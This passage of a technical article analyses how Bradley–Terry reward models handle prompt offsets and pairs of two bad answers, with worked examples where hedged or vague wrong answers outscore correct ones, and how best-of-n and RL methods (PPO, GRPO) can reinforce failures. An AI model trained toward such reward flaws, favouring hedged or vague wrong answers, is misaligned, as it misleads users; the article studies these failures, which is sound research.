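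Every model spreads the prompts further apart than the human raters did. On HelpSteer, the same was true of all 18 scorers tested, with shares from 0.45 to 0.65. Ten had learned from pairs, three from ratings and two from both, and the other three were general language models used as judges. So the pairwise loss can't explain all of the extra spread.

Only one person rated each HelpSteer response, and random error in ratings lowers the human share. Correcting for this raises the share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable we assume the raters were. At the top of that range, little excess is left to explain. The corrected figure for HelpSteer2 stays close to zero, but annotators rated those responses in sequence and may have graded them relative to each other, which would hide differences between prompts.

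On HelpSteer, prompts with higher scores tend to have better-rated responses. For the six models, a prompt's average score correlates with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Part of this comes from the models recognising individual good responses, since the same four responses go into both averages. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the model's average from two of the responses and the human average from the other two, the correlation dropped to between 0.22 and 0.31. This is stronger than it looks, because the human ratings of the two halves correlate with each other at only 0.38.

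The correlation was much weaker on a set of Reddit posts, with votes in place of ratings. It was 0.08 to 0.24, and 0.00 to 0.09 with separate halves, although the votes on the two halves correlated at 0.54. Votes are a poor measure of quality, since they also depend on how many people saw the post. Still, a level that tracks quality on one kind of prompt may not do so on another.

Some of the variation has little to do with quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length and found that all 17 released models they checked gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings barely differed between the two halves.

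They also replaced every prompt with the same short instruction and scored the original responses again. One might expect the clustering to disappear, but on HelpSteer2 the six models' shares were still 0.44 to 0.59. Responses to one prompt tend to have the same subject and a similar style, and that is apparently enough to give them similar scores. What did mostly disappear was the link with quality. On HelpSteer, the correlation between average scores and average human ratings fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. This makes sense, because "35 days" is only a wrong answer to someone who asked about a 28-day deadline. (A long answer to an instruction such as "Please respond" is an odd input, so some of the drop may come from that.)

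### The same pairs, trained twice

Released models differ in too many ways to show what the loss itself does, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on the same 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, some with the Bradley–Terry loss and some to predict the human rating of each response. They trained each version with five random seeds. At 1.7 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry models averaged a between-prompt share of 0.71 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.45 for the models trained on ratings.

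Across individual runs, the share ranged from 0.43 to 0.48 for the rating-trained models and from 0.56 to 0.81 for the Bradley–Terry models. The Bradley–Terry runs all used the same data and settings, so chance alone made a large difference to how far apart the prompts' scores ended up. The settings also had an effect. Each loss had its own learning rate and batch size, and when the Bradley–Terry models used those of the rating-trained models, their average share fell to 0.60.

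Spreading prompts' score levels further apart would be fine if prompts with better responses had higher levels. One way to check is to test whether a response scores higher when *another* response to the same prompt is rated higher, after adjusting for its own rating. In the rating-trained models, each standard deviation increase in the other response's rating was associated with a score 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations higher. In the Bradley–Terry models, the effect ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, so there was no consistent evidence that their score levels reflected how well prompts were answered.

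Yet the released pair-trained models show the effect, at 0.08 to 0.16. Two of them have the same model family and sizes as the small Bradley–Terry models, so size can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is their training data, which may also have included HelpSteer. The loss leaves each prompt's score level undetermined in both cases, but the level isn't random, because a network trained on enough suitable comparisons from other prompts can give a new prompt roughly the right level. For C and D, that depends on whether those comparisons included enough in which a true answer beat a false one.

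## Do these labels raise the scores of mediocre answers?

Response C, which gives the wrong deadline of 35 days, goes into the training data as a winner. The obvious worry is that the reward model will then treat it as a good answer. Whether that can happen depends on what we compare its score with:

| What "inflated" could mean | Can labels on both-bad pairs cause it? |
|---|---|
| C's score is higher than it should be | The loss defines no correct value, so the claim has no meaning without an anchor |
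| C scores higher than a better answer to the same prompt | Yes, if the labels teach the model to reward a feature of C and too few pairs compare C with the better answer |
| C scores higher than a better answer to another prompt | Yes, through the same feature or because the loss leaves each prompt's level free |

Labeling C as better than D raises C's score, but the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so C has no true score to exceed. We can call C's score inflated only by comparing it with another answer's score or with a cutoff.

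### How a wrong answer can outscore a right one

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose response H says that the deadline is probably around 35 days, though it can vary. H is as wrong as C, but it is hedged. A response's score is the sum of two weights, one added only if it is wrong and the other only if it is hedged.

Annotators prefer H to C 90% of the time, which is sensible because H at least warns the user that the date is uncertain. Both responses are wrong, so only the hedging weight can account for this preference, and it becomes log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. In the mixed pairs, neither response is hedged, and annotators prefer A, which correctly gives 28 days, to C 85% of the time. The weight for being wrong is therefore −log(0.85/0.15) = −1.73.

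| Response | Wrong | Hedged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (28 days) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (35 days) | 1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| H (probably around 35 days) | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |

H now scores 0.46 higher than the correct answer (using unrounded weights), and the model predicts that 61% of people would prefer H. Nobody compared A with H, and a large majority chose sensibly in both kinds of pair.

The prompt offset doesn't affect this, because it cancels when we compare H with A. The number of both-bad pairs doesn't matter either. If annotators prefer H 90% of the time, a hundred pairs give the same hedging weight as a hundred thousand.

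The error comes from adding the benefit of a hedge, measured among wrong answers, to the penalty for being wrong, measured among unhedged answers. People may like a hedge on a wrong answer and still prefer the right answer. A model with more features would have the same problem. Even if the scores of A, C and H could each vary freely, the labels would put A 1.73 above C and H 2.20 above C, so H would still be 0.46 above A. Every Bradley–Terry model adds gaps this way when it has no direct comparison between two answers.

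### What direct comparisons change

Suppose annotators now compare H with A as well, and prefer A 80% of the time. No set of scores can fit all three percentages, so training finds a compromise. If there are equally many pairs of each kind, it looks like this:

| Pair | Annotators' choice | Model without A–H pairs | Model with A–H pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| H over C | 90% | 90% | 82% |
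| A over H | 80% | 39% | 72% |

All three predictions in the last column are off by about 7.5 percentage points, but the order is right, with A scoring 0.97 above H. With 1,200 pairs of each of the other two kinds, only 100 comparisons of A with H are needed to make their scores equal, and any more put A ahead. Adding more both-bad pairs raises the number needed for equal scores, but never above 200.

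More comparisons between the right answer and mediocre ones are needed when people find the right answer hard to recognise. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* constructs a case with a best, a middle and a worst item, in which evaluators easily see that the middle item beats the worst but hardly notice what makes the best one better. In one setting, 88% prefer the middle item to the worst, while only 60% prefer the best item to each of the others. Although the majority is right about every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the middle item first when all pairs are compared equally often. Correcting the order would take over 1.4 times as many comparisons of the best and middle items as of each other pair. Something similar could easily happen with legal deadlines, because anyone can see that a hedged answer is more cautious, but an annotator has to look up the rule to see that 28 days is correct.

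A reward model can rank answers correctly and still score a bad one too close to a good one. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, give a small example with a robot crossing a grid. One path is good, one is bad, and one is slightly worse. Each pair is compared once, and every label is correct, but the learned weights don't show that the good path is far better than the other two. This is expected, because with one label per pair, the likelihood doesn't favor putting the middle path closer to the bottom than to the top. The weights improved when a person also specified that the gap between the good and the bad path was about twice the gap between the two bad ones.

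### When both-bad pairs only sort the bottom

There is a good case that the worry is exaggerated. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that if people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the model is flexible enough to express them, the best fit reproduces the real preference probabilities for essentially every pair that the data cover. Suppose H and C are both wrong answers, and people prefer A to H 80% of the time, H to C 90%, and A to C 97%. These preferences fit the formula because the score gap between A and H plus the gap between H and C equals the gap between A and C. With enough pairs of all three kinds, the comparisons of H with C only settle the order of the two wrong answers, and adding more of them cannot raise H's score above A's.

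But the guarantee applies only to pairs that annotators have compared. In the hedging example, the model reproduces both observed percentages exactly but still ranks A and H in the wrong order. Even a large set of mixed pairs must therefore include the kind of bad answer that wins both-bad comparisons.

A more flexible model doesn't remove this requirement and can make the error more persistent. Suppose the data contain no comparison of A with H but include a hedged correct answer, and people prefer the plain correct answer to it 70% of the time. The two-weight model has to use the same hedging weight for right and wrong answers. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, that weight settles at 0.41, and H drops to 1.33 below A. A more flexible model can learn that hedging raises the scores of wrong answers and lowers the scores of right ones. It then fits all the labels exactly, and H stays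 0.46 above A.

### What the loss recovers from best-of-*N* data

In practice, developers often create pairs by sampling *N* responses to one prompt, marking the best as chosen, and taking the rejected response from the rest. If all *N* are wrong, this produces a both-bad pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which scores the Bradley–Terry loss recovers from such data. They assumed that every response has a true quality and that the judge always identifies the best one. The result depends on where the rejected response comes from:

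| Rejected response | Scores recovered with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| A separate single sample | Log of how much likelier the response is as the best of *N* than as a single sample, plus *c*(*x*) |
| The worst of a separate batch of *N* | Log of how much likelier it is as the best of *N* than as the worst of *N*, plus *c*(*x*) |
| A random other response from the same batch | No simple formula, but the gaps approach those of the separate single sample as *N* grows |
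| The worst response from the same batch | No simple formula, but the gaps approach those of the separate worst response as *N* grows |

Developers normally use a single batch, in which the chosen response is always truly better than the rejected one, so the best-fitting gaps are again infinite. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for models with bounded scores, the average squared difference between the single-batch gaps and the corresponding separate-batch gaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/(*N* − 1) when the rejected response is picked at random, and exponentially when it is the worst one.

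Both formulas keep the true order of the answers to a prompt, so with a perfect judge and unlimited data, a mediocre answer can't score higher than a better answer to the same prompt.

It can still overtake a better answer to a different one. Suppose a prompt has a very large number of possible answers, and let *u* be the share of the language model's answers that a given response beats. The chance of being the best of *N* is then *N u*<sup>*N*−1</sup> times the chance of being a single sample. Apart from a constant, the score is

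$$(N-1)\log u$$

if the rejected response is a separate single sample, and

$$(N-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

if it is the worst of a separate batch. For *N* = 4, this gives:

| Share of answers beaten | Score with a single sample as rejected | Score with the worst of a batch as rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.32 | 6.59 |
| 50% | −2.08 | 0 |
| 10% | −6.91 | −6.59 |

The only aspect of a response's quality that affects its score is how it ranks among the language model's answers to that prompt. If the model nearly always gets the appeal deadline wrong, C might beat 90% of its answers. If the model nearly always gives the library's correct opening time, response G, which is correct but has a long preamble, might beat only half. With equal constants for the two prompts, C outscores G by 1.76 in the middle column and by 6.59 in the last. If the model improved until half of its answers gave the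 correct deadline, C could beat at most the other half, and its score in the middle column would fall to −2.08 or lower.

The choice of rejected response also affects how close a mediocre answer's score is to the top scores. In the middle column, an answer that beats half of the others scores 1.76 below the 90% answer and 4.83 above the 10% answer. In the last column, its score is exactly halfway between theirs.

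Because the constants are free, a real network might learn from other prompts that C is wrong and give it a lower score. The constants could also make the problem worse, as happened when the centering penalty put C above G. The hedging weight can cause the same kind of error even when the offsets are equal. With the weights from the example, H's score of 0.46 is higher than that of a plain correct answer to any prompt, because every such answer scores 0.

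Increasing *N* widens the gaps that the model has to learn, which makes the order easier to recover from a few labels. But it also concentrates the comparisons on fewer responses. If the rejected response is the worst of a batch and *N* is large, almost all the comparisons are between the very best and worst responses, so mediocre answers hardly appear in the data.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this trade-off on 16 artificial items with known scores. A larger *N* gave better accuracy with few pairs. From 8,192 pairs on, *N* = 2 was at least as good, and with 131,072 pairs it beat *N* = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. They then ran a test with real prompts, answers from a Llama model, and another reward model as the judge. In this test, 2,048 pairs with *N* = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with *N* = 2. Smaller values of *N* caught up with larger ones as the data grew but did not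 overtake them.

### Flawed answers that do outscore better ones

Existing reward models often make the kind of error in the hedging example. The "hard" test in *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs a better answer in a plainer style with a worse answer in a more attractive one. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of five reward models on this test, which ranged from 44.6% to 60.0% and averaged 52.5%, barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues then edited only the final layer, which turns internal features into a score, to make it rely less on attributes such as length and confidence. Average accuracy rose to 60.8%, so the weights on such features caused at least some of the errors.

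Vagueness is closer to hedging. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to produce vaguer versions of answers to 100 mostly scientific questions, and compared the choices of four reward models with those of human judges. The models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time, mainly because the models chose the vague versions too often.

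Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a remedy much like adding comparisons of A with H. They took training pairs in which neither response was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to make it vaguer, and trained the reward models to score the original chosen response above the rewrite. Disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, with almost no change in performance on a general benchmark. The same approach slightly increased disagreement about flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already favored flattering answers less often than people did.

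*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) provides a weaker hint about hedging itself. Its control model was trained on 1,000 pairs in which the chosen responses had more hedging words than the rejected ones (an average of 6.05 against 4.43), and it still preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test cases. This may be because the harmful answers in the test also tended to be more hedged. But the chosen responses in training were also longer, and in 41% of the pairs only the chosen response had an exclamation mark, so hedging may not be the cause.

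None of these studies traces the errors to both-bad pairs. A reward model could just as well learn to reward hedging or polish from pairs of good answers. Higher scores for hedging are especially likely to come from both-bad pairs, though, because hedging a wrong answer does improve it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of both-bad pairs in the training data and measured how the scores of mediocre answers change. A fairly easy experiment would keep the prompts and the number of pairs fixed, change only the share of both-bad pairs, and score the same set of right, hedged wrong and plain wrong answers after each training run. The hedging example suggests that the number of pairs comparing hedged wrong answers with right ones could matter more than the share itself, so it would be worth varying that too.

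The closest experiment is by Pukdee and colleagues. They used prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, sampled four responses to each, and paired the best with one of the others at random. In some versions they made low-scoring responses more common in the pool, and in others high-scoring ones. With 512 training pairs, the reward model got better at telling harmful answers from acceptable ones when low-scoring responses were more common, and considerably worse when high-scoring ones were. This is some evidence that more bad answers in the data don't necessarily make a model worse at telling bad from good. However, "low-scoring" here means low for that prompt, so we don't know how many pairs contained two unacceptable responses, and the test measured only whether the model ranked pairs correctly.

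*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* comes close to testing this with an artificial set of 16 items. It varied the rejected items from mostly poor to mostly good and adjusted the chosen items to match. When most comparisons were between two poor items, the data connected the 16 items badly and gave low accuracy over the full range. The same happened when most comparisons were between two good items, so the problem was the narrow range of comparisons rather than the poor quality of the items.

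The same work also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several real datasets and tested them on general-purpose prompts. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, where GPT-4o-mini judged most of the chosen responses unsafe, ranked 74.8% of test pairs correctly. The model trained on HH-RLHF, where pairs of unsafe responses were much rarer, ranked 74.0% correctly. The datasets differ in many other ways, but a large share of unsafe chosen responses evidently doesn't ruin a model's ability to rank ordinary answers.

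*AIR* (2025) varied the absolute quality of the pairs while controlling the difference in quality within them. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 improved results by 9.35 points overall and 17.1 points on a reasoning benchmark, compared with pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. But the study trained a chatbot on the pairs using direct preference optimization, without a separate reward model, and measured the quality of its answers. The chatbot trained on the lower-scoring pairs could have done worse because it learned from worse examples, even if a reward model trained on the same pairs would have scored mediocre answers correctly.

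## Does the missing level matter when choosing among answers to one prompt?

Suppose a chatbot has produced only the two wrong answers to the appeal question, C (35 days) and D (no deadline), and must show the user one of them. It shows C whether the reward model scores them −4 and −5 or 6 and 5, because only the gap between the scores matters. The level matters if the chatbot can also show neither answer.

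### Best-of-*n* picks the same answer at any level

In best-of-*n*, a prompt offset *c*(*x*) moves the scores of all *n* candidates by the same amount, so the winner stays the same:

$$\arg\max_i \big[r(x,y_i)+c(x)\big]=\arg\max_i\, r(x,y_i)$$

The same offset can't change the outcome when developers select among responses to a single prompt, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that it can when developers select from responses to many prompts at once.

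Labels on both-bad pairs help the reward model pick the least harmful answer when every candidate is bad. But a ranking can't produce an answer that isn't among the candidates. If 2% of the chatbot's answers to a prompt are acceptable, the chance that 16 samples contain none is 0.98<sup>16</sup>, or 72%. In those cases, even a perfect ranking returns an unacceptable answer. The chatbot would need 35 samples for a better-than-even chance of at least one acceptable answer, and 149 for a 95% chance.

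If the 2% is an average over many prompts, the problem is worse. Suppose the chatbot gives an acceptable answer 4% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half. Sixteen samples then contain no acceptable answer 76% of the time, and on half the prompts drawing more samples won't help.

### Good levels don't make good choices

A scorer can also have the opposite fault, giving informative levels but ranking the answers to each prompt poorly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this in language models used as judges. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data.

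Across all the answers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which a developer might consider good enough. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets, the correlation fell to 0.27. Picking the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random pick. It found the best of the four answers for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

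The overall correlation was higher mainly because GPT-5's scores and the reference scores tended to be higher on the same prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, and best-of-*n* can't use those differences. Landesberg also rescaled the scores of five judges to match the reference scores better without changing their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the benefit of choosing by score hardly changed.

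Another problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons. Comparing the two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, raised its share of the possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2% on the same pairs. But direct comparison did worse in a smaller test, where GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four answers and achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement, versus 26.2% with separate scores.

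A Bradley–Terry reward model should do better on ties, because it outputs a continuous number and trains on exactly the differences that best-of-*n* uses. Landesberg didn't test any, so we can't assume the 21% applies to them. For these models too, overall correlation with quality is weak evidence of how well they choose among answers to one prompt.

There is no reason to expect a bad winner to have a narrow lead over the runner-up, because the size of a Bradley–Terry score gap doesn't depend on whether the answers are good. In Landesberg's data, when GPT-5 gave one answer a larger lead, the best available answer tended to be slightly worse (a correlation of −0.13), partly because some large leads occurred on prompts where all four answers were mediocre. This is weak evidence, though, since the top score was tied for 99% of prompts.

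### When more samples mean more false acceptances

A chatbot that can decline to answer needs a score with a meaningful zero. Rho and Lee trained a reward model on choices in which the annotator could also reject both responses, so that a score above zero means the response is acceptable. They then asked how often best-of-*n* selects a response that scores above zero but is actually unacceptable, which they call a false acceptance.

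They argue that on hard prompts, where acceptable responses are rare, false acceptances become more common as *n* grows. Adding a bad candidate cannot remove a false acceptance, because the new candidate replaces the winner only if it scores higher, and it is then a false acceptance too. If the winner was acceptable or scored below zero, the new candidate may become a false acceptance. The extra sample could instead be acceptable, which would help, but this seldom happens on a hard prompt.

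The argument stops holding when *n* is large. Once some bad candidate almost always scores above zero, more bad candidates can hardly add false acceptances, while each sample still has a small chance of being acceptable. A simple calculation shows the turn. Suppose that 2% of responses are acceptable, that the reward model wrongly scores 5% of the bad ones above zero, and that an acceptable response always wins if there is one. The chance of a false acceptance is then

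$$0.98^n\,\big(1-0.95^n\big)$$

| Samples (*n*) | No acceptable candidate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 5% |
| 4 | 92% | 17% |
| 16 | 72% | 41% |
| 25 | 60% | 44% |
| 32 | 52% | 42% |
| 100 | 13% | 13% |

The peak is at 25 samples. The assumption that an acceptable response always wins is optimistic. If unacceptable responses sometimes get very high scores by mistake, the decline after the peak could be much slower.

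The middle column falls throughout, so best-of-*n* returns fewer bad answers as *n* grows. However, the number of bad answers with a passing score rises at first. More samples therefore help a system that always shows the winner, but a system that shows the winner only if its score passes will at first show more bad answers.

Rho and Lee tested this with film reviews. They trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model from Google, to continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone. They then had it write two continuations for each of 12,000 openings from negative reviews. A sentiment classifier rated each continuation from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counted as acceptable. In place of human annotators, a program added random noise to the two ratings and to a score of 0 for "neither", then chose the option with the highest total. The reward model learned from 10,000 of these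 choices.

The noise was large compared with the ratings. Even when both continuations had the worst possible rating, the simulated annotator would choose "neither" only 58% of the time, so it still often labeled a terrible continuation as the winner.

With one sample per prompt, the reward model produced 104 false acceptances. With the best of 32, it produced 210, although the average rating of the winners improved. To reduce false acceptances, Rho and Lee split the 32 samples into two batches of 16. After the first batch, the system returns the best response if its score clears a cutoff. Otherwise, it samples the second batch and compares the best score of all 32 with a higher cutoff. If that score is also too low, the system can decline to answer.

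The cutoffs rise because the best of many bad responses has a higher score than a typical one. Rho and Lee set them using prompts on which the model nearly always failed. From 500 candidate prompts with 150 responses each, they kept those where significantly fewer than 5% of responses scored above zero, which in practice means at most one of the 150. They pooled the scores from these prompts. If *F*(*r*) is the share of pooled scores at or below *r*, the cutoff τ<sub>*n*</sub> for *n* samples satisfies

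$$F(\tau_n)^n = F(0)$$

The best of *n* responses to a hard prompt then clears the cutoff as rarely as a single response clears zero. The cutoffs were 0.599 for 16 samples and 0.748 for 32. One weakness is that hard prompts are identified using the reward model's own scores. If the model wrongly gives high scores to many bad responses to a prompt, the calculation leaves that prompt out.

The raised cutoffs worked, at a considerable price:

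| Method | False acceptances | Acceptable winners rejected | Share of acceptable winners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cutoff at zero | 210 | 74 | 95.4% |
| Two batches, cutoff at zero | 225 | 73 | 95.4% |
| Two batches, raised cutoffs | 63 | 548 | 65.7% |

The system avoided 147 false acceptances but rejected an additional 474 acceptable responses, about three for each false acceptance avoided. That may be worthwhile for legal deadlines but not for film reviews. The average rating of the selected responses fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The middle row shows that the raised cutoffs, not the batches, made the system more reliable. Stopping early mainly saved time, cutting the average from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds with the cutoff at zero. Rho and Lee don't report results for a single batch of 32 with the raised cutoff, which might have been as reliable.

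All these methods use the same reward model, with its zero fixed by the "neither" choices. The experiment therefore doesn't compare it with a plain Bradley–Terry model, for which a cutoff at zero would have no fixed meaning. It also doesn't isolate hard prompts, since the counts cover the whole test set and about 81% of the best-of-32 winners were acceptable. The reported counts for each method add up to 2,000, but the stated number of test prompts is 1,000, so one of those numbers is wrong unless each prompt was used twice. The experiment also used a tiny model to write positive film reviews, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot giving legal information.

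### The optimum of reinforcement learning

Best-of-*n* leaves the language model as it is, whereas reinforcement learning changes it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, give the usual objective, which for one prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the language model gives each answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy, usually the model before this training. The second term is a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the reference. The best policy is

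$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Written in terms of π\*, the objective is β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*. A prompt offset *c*(*x*) multiplies both the numerator of π\* and *Z*(*x*) by *e*<sup>*c*(*x*)/β</sup>, so it cancels.

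The optimum can still favour a bad answer. Suppose the model starts out giving the correct answer, A, only 2% of the time:

| Response | Score | Before training | Optimum with β = 1 | Optimum with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (28 days) | −2 | 2% | 19% | 70% |
| C (35 days) | −4 | 40% | 53% | 25% |
| D (no deadline) | −5 | 58% | 28% | 5% |

Adding 10 to all three scores would change nothing in the table. With β = 1, training makes C more common even though the reward model correctly ranks A first. A weaker penalty fixes this, but only because the model sometimes gave the right answer before training. If it had given only C and D, in the same proportions, C would rise to 84% with β = 0.5 and approach 100% as β shrinks, so the model would state the wrong deadline almost every time.

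### What happens to the offset during training

In practice, training approaches the optimum through many small updates. The simplest method samples an answer and changes its probability in proportion to its score. Suppose a model gives C and D equally often. If C scores −4 and D scores −5, sampling C changes the log-odds of C over D by −2 times the step size, and sampling D changes them by +2.5 times the step size. If the scores are 6 and 5, the changes are +3 and −2.5 times the step size. The average is +0.25 times the step size in both cases, so the offset has no effect on average, but it makes the updates noisy because each one is far larger than the average.

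Subtracting a baseline from the score removes this noise, and the result is called the advantage. If the baseline is the average score, C has an advantage of 0.5 and D has an advantage of −0.5, and sampling either one raises the log-odds by 0.25.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method, trains a second network to predict the baseline from the prompt and the answer so far. This removes the offset only if the network has learned it. If the network predicts −8 for the appeal prompt, C and D get advantages of 4 and 3, and training encourages whichever answer the model samples. If it predicts −2, they get −2 and −3, and training discourages both. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can make different updates with two reward models that differ only by an offset, even if the baseline network starts from the same weights. The offset doesn't affect direct preference optimization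 or their own method, which updates on the difference between two answers' scores. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred their method's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. Their method also differs from PPO in how it assigns credit to individual words, so the offset may explain only part of that result.

Some developers skip the baseline network and whiten the scores across a batch of prompts, subtracting the batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes a constant shared by all prompts but leaves the differences between them. If the batch average is 0, an answer that scores −4 gets a negative advantage and one that scores 6 gets a positive one, even if both are C with different offsets. Released reward models' scores differ greatly between prompts, and these differences stay in the advantage, where they don't help the model tell better answers to a prompt from worse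 ones.

The missing level seems to do limited damage. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used batch-wide whitening with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 pairs. With one sampled answer per prompt, the chatbot scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark. A chatbot trained by comparing four answers to each prompt, which removes the offset exactly, scored 46.8. For harder tasks, Hu and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's average reward and then whitening across the batch, which also removes the offset.

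### Rewarding the least bad answer

The rival method in that comparison was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Consider four unacceptable answers to the appeal question and four correct answers to the library question:

| Group | Scores | Advantages |
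|---|---|---|
| Four unacceptable answers | −6, −5, −5, −4 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| Four correct answers | 4, 5, 5, 6 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the least bad answer in the first group as strongly as the best answer in the second. This would happen even if the reward model's levels were perfectly accurate, because GRPO subtracts those levels.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gaps. Scores of −5.02, −5, −5 and −4.98 would give the same advantages as scores with proportionally larger gaps, although differences that small are probably noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry-style model. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, found no significant difference between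 normalisation methods in its training. The results probably differ because small gaps do less harm when the rewards are less noisy.

A right-or-wrong reward avoids the problem. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all get a reward of 0, so their advantages are also 0. *PAPO* (2026) treats this as a drawback because the model then learns nothing from the group. In its example, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, though this includes groups in which every answer was right. With a reward model's graded scores, at least one answer in nearly every group gets a positive advantage, even if all the answers are bad.

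Whether that is harmful is disputed. *RLP* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning during a model's initial training, calls such updates "not pathological", since a positive advantage only means that a sample is less harmful than the others. These updates do improve the average score. If the four bad answers start equally likely, one update with a step size of 0.5 raises their expected score from −5 to −4.68. *RLP* also expects the less harmful samples to become useful with further training. That is plausible for a line of reasoning that can improve gradually, but making "35 days" more likely doesn't bring the model any closer to saying "28 days".

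If the group contains a correct answer, A, at −2, along with C at −4 and two copies of D at −5, the advantages are 1.63 for A, 0 for C and −0.82 for each D, so GRPO no longer reinforces C. But if only 2% of the model's answers are correct, 92% of groups of four contain no correct answer. Reinforcing C in those groups tends to make A less likely, as well as D.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, measured how often GRPO reinforces failures. They trained a language model to judge which of two solutions to a coding or mathematics problem was correct, with a graded reward that was negative whenever the verdict was wrong. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of all samples were wrong verdicts with a positive advantage. Their remedy is to use the group average as the baseline only if it is above a fixed threshold for correctness, and the threshold itself otherwise:

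$$b=\max\big(R_{\text{min}},\,\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$$

No answer below the threshold can then have a positive advantage. The results were mixed. After training on coding problems, the model averaged 65.5% accuracy on coding, compared with 67.1% for GRPO, and 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 60.2% for GRPO. After training on mathematics, it was 1.5 points worse than GRPO on mathematics and about equal on coding. Discouraging every answer in a group also moves probability to answers that the model didn't sample, some of which may be worse.

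With a threshold of 0 and no division by the standard deviation, the four bad answers above would get advantages of −6, −5, −5 and −4, so training would discourage all of them, but the least bad one would be discouraged least. Adding an offset of 10, which doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, raises their scores to 4, 5, 5 and 6. The average is then above the threshold, and the least bad answer gets a positive advantage again.

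## Can one score cutoff separate acceptable from unacceptable answers?

A chatbot that may decline to answer compares each score with a fixed number. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring responses from many prompts compares scores across those prompts. In both cases the prompt offset no longer cancels.

Take the two wrong answers about the appeal deadline, C and D, and the two correct answers about the library's opening time, F and G. Here are their scores from two reward models:

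| Response | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| C (wrong) | −1 | 4 |
| D (wrong) | −2 | 3 |
| F (correct) | 2 | 2 |
| G (correct, long preamble) | 1 | 1 |

The second model differs only in that it adds 5 to the scores on the appeal prompt. Both models have the same loss on these pairs, and best-of-*n* returns C and F with either. But with a cutoff at 0, the first model accepts only the two correct answers, F and G, while the second accepts all four. Raising the cutoff doesn't fix this, because any cutoff that rejects D also rejects F and G. If a developer pools the four responses and keeps the top half, the first model selects F and G, while the second selects C and D.

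Offsets cause problems only when they differ between prompts. An offset shared by all prompts wouldn't affect pooled selection, and the developer could raise the cutoff by the same amount.

A simple calculation shows how much damage they can do. Suppose that without offsets, acceptable responses score 1 on average and unacceptable ones −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Now give each prompt a random offset with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. If everything follows a normal distribution, the chance that a response falls on the correct side of a cutoff at 0 is

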